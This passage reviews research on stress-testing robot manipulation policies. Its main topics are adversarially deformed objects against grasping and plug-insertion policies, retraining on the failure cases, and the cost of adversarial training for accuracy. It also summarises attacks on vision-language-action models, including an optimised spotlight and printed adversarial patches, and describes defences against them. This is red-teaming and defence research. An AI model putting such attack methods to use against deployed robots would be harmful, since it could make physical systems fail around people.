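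Either a person or a vision-language model can choose the handles. When the model chooses, the program marks 25 numbered points on four views of the object and prompts GPT-4o to suggest groups of points to move. It then prompts GPT-4o to pick the group that would give a realistic object likely to make a grasping policy fail. The suggestions were poor for USB plugs, which Goel and colleagues attribute to a lack of such parts in the model's training data.

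The search needs no gradients from the policy or the simulator. In each of ten rounds, it tests ten shapes, keeps the ones with the lowest task success, copies them and randomly changes about half of their handle positions. One search takes between half an hour and four hours on a single graphics card. An optional limit $\tau$ caps the average distance the handles move. If the handles move 20 mm on average and $\tau$ is 5 mm, the program shrinks every movement to a quarter of its length.

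#### Three tasks in simulation

The grasping tests used the Contact-GraspNet policy and 22 objects from the YCB household set. The robot attempted to grasp each shape 64 times. To succeed, it had to lift the object and hold it through a 10 cm sideways shake. The other tasks were pushing a USB plug into a socket, tested with two different policies, and opening a drawer. The table gives the largest relative fall in performance that each search found. For example, a drop in success rate from 80% to 20% is a fall of 75%.

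| Task | Handles chosen by the model | Handles chosen by a person | With limited movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 76% | 63% | 58% |
| Drawer | 62% | 99% | 45% |
| Plug, policy using positions only | 67% | 74% | 61% |
| Plug, policy also using a point cloud | 78% | 72% | 43% |

On the grasping task, random deformations using the same model-chosen handles did nearly as well as the full search. The largest fall they produced was 65%, compared with 76% for the full search, so the optimisation added 11 points.

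Both figures also describe the worst shape among many, which exaggerates the effect. If the deformations did nothing and the true success rate was 80%, rates measured over 64 attempts per shape would typically vary by about 5 percentage points. The worst of 100 shapes would then score around 67%, a relative fall of 16% due to chance alone. Retesting the chosen shapes with fresh attempts would remove this bias, and the trials on real arms did so for four of them.

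The policy that inserts plugs from positions alone receives the arm's joint angles, the gripper's pose and an estimate of where the socket is. It has no camera input, so it can't be misled by how a strange shape looks. It fails because the deformed plug behaves differently in the gripper. In one example, the plug rotates between the fingers when it touches the socket.

#### Retraining on the failures

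Goel and colleagues retrained only the insertion policies, continuing the original reinforcement learning on a mix of the ordinary plug and the deformed ones. To test the retrained policies on a real xArm 6, they printed two of the deformed plugs and made 40 attempts with each, without adjusting the policies further.

| Policy and shape | Deformed plug, before → after | Ordinary plug, before → after |
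|---|---|---|
| Positions only, shape 1, simulated | 25.0% → 87.8% | 96% → 87.5% |
| Positions only, shape 2, simulated | 45.0% → 93.8% | 96% → 96.0% |
| Point cloud, five shapes, simulated | 31.3% → 81.3% | 86% → 87.3% |
| Positions only, shape 1, real arm | 22.5% → 90.0% | 90% → 85.0% |
| Positions only, shape 2, real arm | 55.0% → 82.5% | 90% → 95.0% |

The retrained arm can insert the deformed plugs, so the earlier failures came from the original policy and not from shapes that made the task impossible. Most attacks on shape don't establish this, and there is no such evidence for the grasping objects. A printed screwdriver lowered success on a real Franka arm from 90% to 35% over 20 attempts per version, close to the result for the mustard bottle, but nobody retrained Contact-GraspNet to see whether it could learn to hold either one.

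The paper describes performance with the ordinary plug as preserved, which is true in two of the three simulated cases. In the third, after training on shape 1, success fell by 8.5 points, more than chance would usually produce in 128 attempts. The 40 attempts on the real arm are too few to detect a loss of that size.

### What a network learns from five difficult objects

All the retrained insertion policies were tested on the same deformed plugs they had trained on. An earlier Berkeley experiment shows how misleading such a test can be. *Dex-Net 3.0* (Mahler, Matl and colleagues, 2017) trained networks to choose where a suction cup should attach. It labelled the training examples with a mechanical model that treats the cup's rim as a ring of springs. A point on the surface counted as good if the ring could lie flat against it without overstretching any spring and the cup could then hold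 the object's weight despite small errors.

One network trained on a broad set of about 1,500 objects plus five difficult 3D-printed ones, and a second trained only on those five. The researchers chose the five for their curved and narrow surfaces and did not use a search to optimise their shapes. The table also includes a simple rule that picks a flat area near the object's centre. Each method made 125 attempts on simple objects, 125 on everyday ones and 100 on the difficult five.

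| Method | Simple objects | Everyday objects | Five difficult objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, broad training set | 98% | 82% | 58% |
| Network, five difficult objects only | 77% | 67% | 81% |
| Flat area near the centre | 94% | 86% | 62% |

Training on difficult objects raised performance on those objects by 23 points but lowered it by 15 to 21 points on everything else. The specialised network did worse than the simple rule on ordinary objects, so it had apparently learned the five shapes rather than how to handle awkward shapes in general. Mahler and colleagues similarly conclude that the method works on complex objects if the training set closely matches them.

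The broad set also included the five objects, but they made up only about 0.3% of it. One likely reason for the 58% is that errors on them hardly affected the total loss. The difficult objects did have good suction points, because the planner succeeded in 92% of 75 attempts when the researchers gave it each object's exact shape and position.

With a two-finger gripper, Dex-Net 2.0 got its best result on eight difficult objects by combining a broad training set with examples of those objects. It therefore seems safer to add difficult shapes to a varied set, and give them enough weight, than to train on them alone.

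### Reaching shapes the robot has never met

Better evidence supports training on varied shapes, adversarial or not, to help with new objects. In *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017), a network trained entirely on randomly generated objects grasped unseen YCB objects with a success rate above 90%. A million random objects worked about as well as a million realistic ones. *ShapeGen* (2026) generates new mugs and kettles from existing demonstrations while keeping functional parts such as handles in the right relation to the task. Policies trained on the generated objects did better with mugs and kettles absent from both the original and generated data. The gain was largest for hanging a mug on a rack, which requires precise alignment.

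*Improving Robotic Grasping Ability Through Deep Shape Generation* comes closer to adversarial training. It generates new training shapes from the features of objects that the robot failed to grasp, and reports better grasping in simulation and on a real robot. The process was run only once, but the paper proposes repeating it for as long as the robot keeps failing, which would make the training fully adversarial.

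None of these studies compares training on shapes from an adversarial search with training on the same number of random deformations. An experimenter could test whether the adversarial shapes are worth the extra computing by training one policy on each set and evaluating both on a third set of objects that neither had encountered in training. The advantage might be small, since random deformations were nearly as damaging as optimised ones for Contact-GraspNet.

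### Opponents that are too strong

A generator that is rewarded whenever the robot fails can easily get a high reward by making objects that no gripper could hold. A network trained on these objects learns only to give every grasp a low score.

Most of the methods here try to keep the task possible by limiting the opponent. Pinto and colleagues allowed only 15 shakes of fixed strength, and about four in five successful grasps survived them. Goel and colleagues fixed parts of each object in place and could also limit how far the handles moved. Neither measure guarantees that a good grasp still exists.

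Another option is to reward the generator for the gap between what is possible and what the robot achieves:

$$\max_S\; \big[G^*(S) - G_\theta(S)\big].$$

$G^*(S)$ is the success rate of the best grasp on shape $S$, and $G_\theta(S)$ is the success rate of the grasp the network chooses. Suppose no grasp can hold object A, while the best grasp on object B works 95% of the time and the network's choice works 40% of the time. A generator that counts only failures ranks A higher, while one that uses the gap $G^*(S) - G_\theta(S)$ gives A a score of zero and B a score of 55 points. $G^*$ is hard to estimate because mechanical formulas have been badly wrong about real fingertips, as happened with the Berkeley cube.

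### What robustness costs

In image classification, training against worst-case pixel changes usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) measured how this loss of accuracy affects a wheeled robot that follows a person, so their results are only indirect evidence about grasping.

One network recognised hand gestures that switched the robot on and off. With ordinary training, it was right on 98.4% of unaltered validation images. Training it to resist changes of one brightness step out of 255 reduced this to 92.8%, and training against two steps, still too small a change for a person to see, reduced it to 71.9%. In seven test scenarios, misread gestures changed the robot's mode 2 times with ordinary training, 2 times with one-step training and 18 times with two-step training.

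A second network steered the robot using a laser scanner. Here the training objective added a safety rule to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_{i} L\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big) + \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i} \max_{x \in D_i} L\big(z_i, f_\theta(x)\big).$$

Each $D_i$ is a set of scans with something less than 20 cm ahead, and $z_i$ is any command other than driving forward. The program used an upper bound on the worst case, so the finished network came with a guarantee. With ordinary training, the robot completed all seven scenarios, but an attacker could make it drive at a large object 10 cm in front of it. Under three increasingly strict versions of the rule, it completed five, four and none of the scenarios. Under the first two versions, it failed only while driving forward, close to the boundary of the forbidden situations. The network had apparently become too cautious near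 the cases covered by the guarantee.

A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested newer training methods on three robot tasks, using 456 models, in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022). They concluded that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. In simulated driving, no model trained against strong attacks could drive safely, while most ordinary models completed all 200 runs in familiar conditions without a crash.

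Their gesture results are more encouraging than that conclusion suggests. The largest vision transformer, trained with the most advanced adversarial method, reached 88.9% accuracy on new ordinary images and 89.7% on validation images under attack. With ordinary training, the same network reached 85.9% and 20.8%. Adversarial training therefore did not reduce this network's accuracy on ordinary images, though a smaller network with ordinary training reached 94.1% on them. The large networks inside today's robot policies might lose less accuracy from adversarial training than the small ones of 2021 did.

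*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that adversarial fine-tuning substantially lowers the ordinary accuracy of vision-language models, and presents a method that reduces this loss. Xu and colleagues' encoder training lowered OpenVLA's ordinary success rate by only about two points. Their program resets the patch to random noise at regular intervals, so the encoder doesn't just learn to ignore one pattern.

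An average over standard tasks can also hide the drawbacks of such training. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) searched for the spotlight colour, brightness, height and beam width that would most harm the performance of SmolVLA, a small VLA. In simulation, the spotlight reduced success to zero, from between 58% and 89% depending on the task suite. They then retrained the model on images with randomly altered colours, which appeared to solve the problem, as success under the spotlight returned almost to normal.

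The retrained model had learned to ignore colour because its training images included red objects shifted to blue while the correct action stayed the same. On a real arm that had to pick either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, the undefended model succeeded 78.8% of the time and the retrained one at most 48.8%, about the rate expected from picking at random. When Watanabe and colleagues varied brightness and saturation but not hue, success rose to 95.0% in ordinary light and 88.8% under the spotlight, so this variation improved both ordinary performance and robustness.

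The shaking and snatching trials had the same good outcome, probably for a related reason. A grip that survives a shake is also better for lifting, so training against the opponent taught the network something it should have learned anyway. Worst-case pixel noise, by contrast, almost never occurs in ordinary use, and a network that learns to withstand it may have to give up fine visual detail that it needs.

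Training against every patch on every task would also take a lot of compute. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore reuse defences between tasks. They train a VLA's image encoder against attacks on each of several source tasks, average the resulting parameter changes, and add the average to the encoder of a policy for a different task. Because changes from different tasks partly cancel, they first scale the average up to the typical size of the individual changes. On a real PiPER arm with printed adversarial patches in view, this raised average success from 20.3% to 45.8%.
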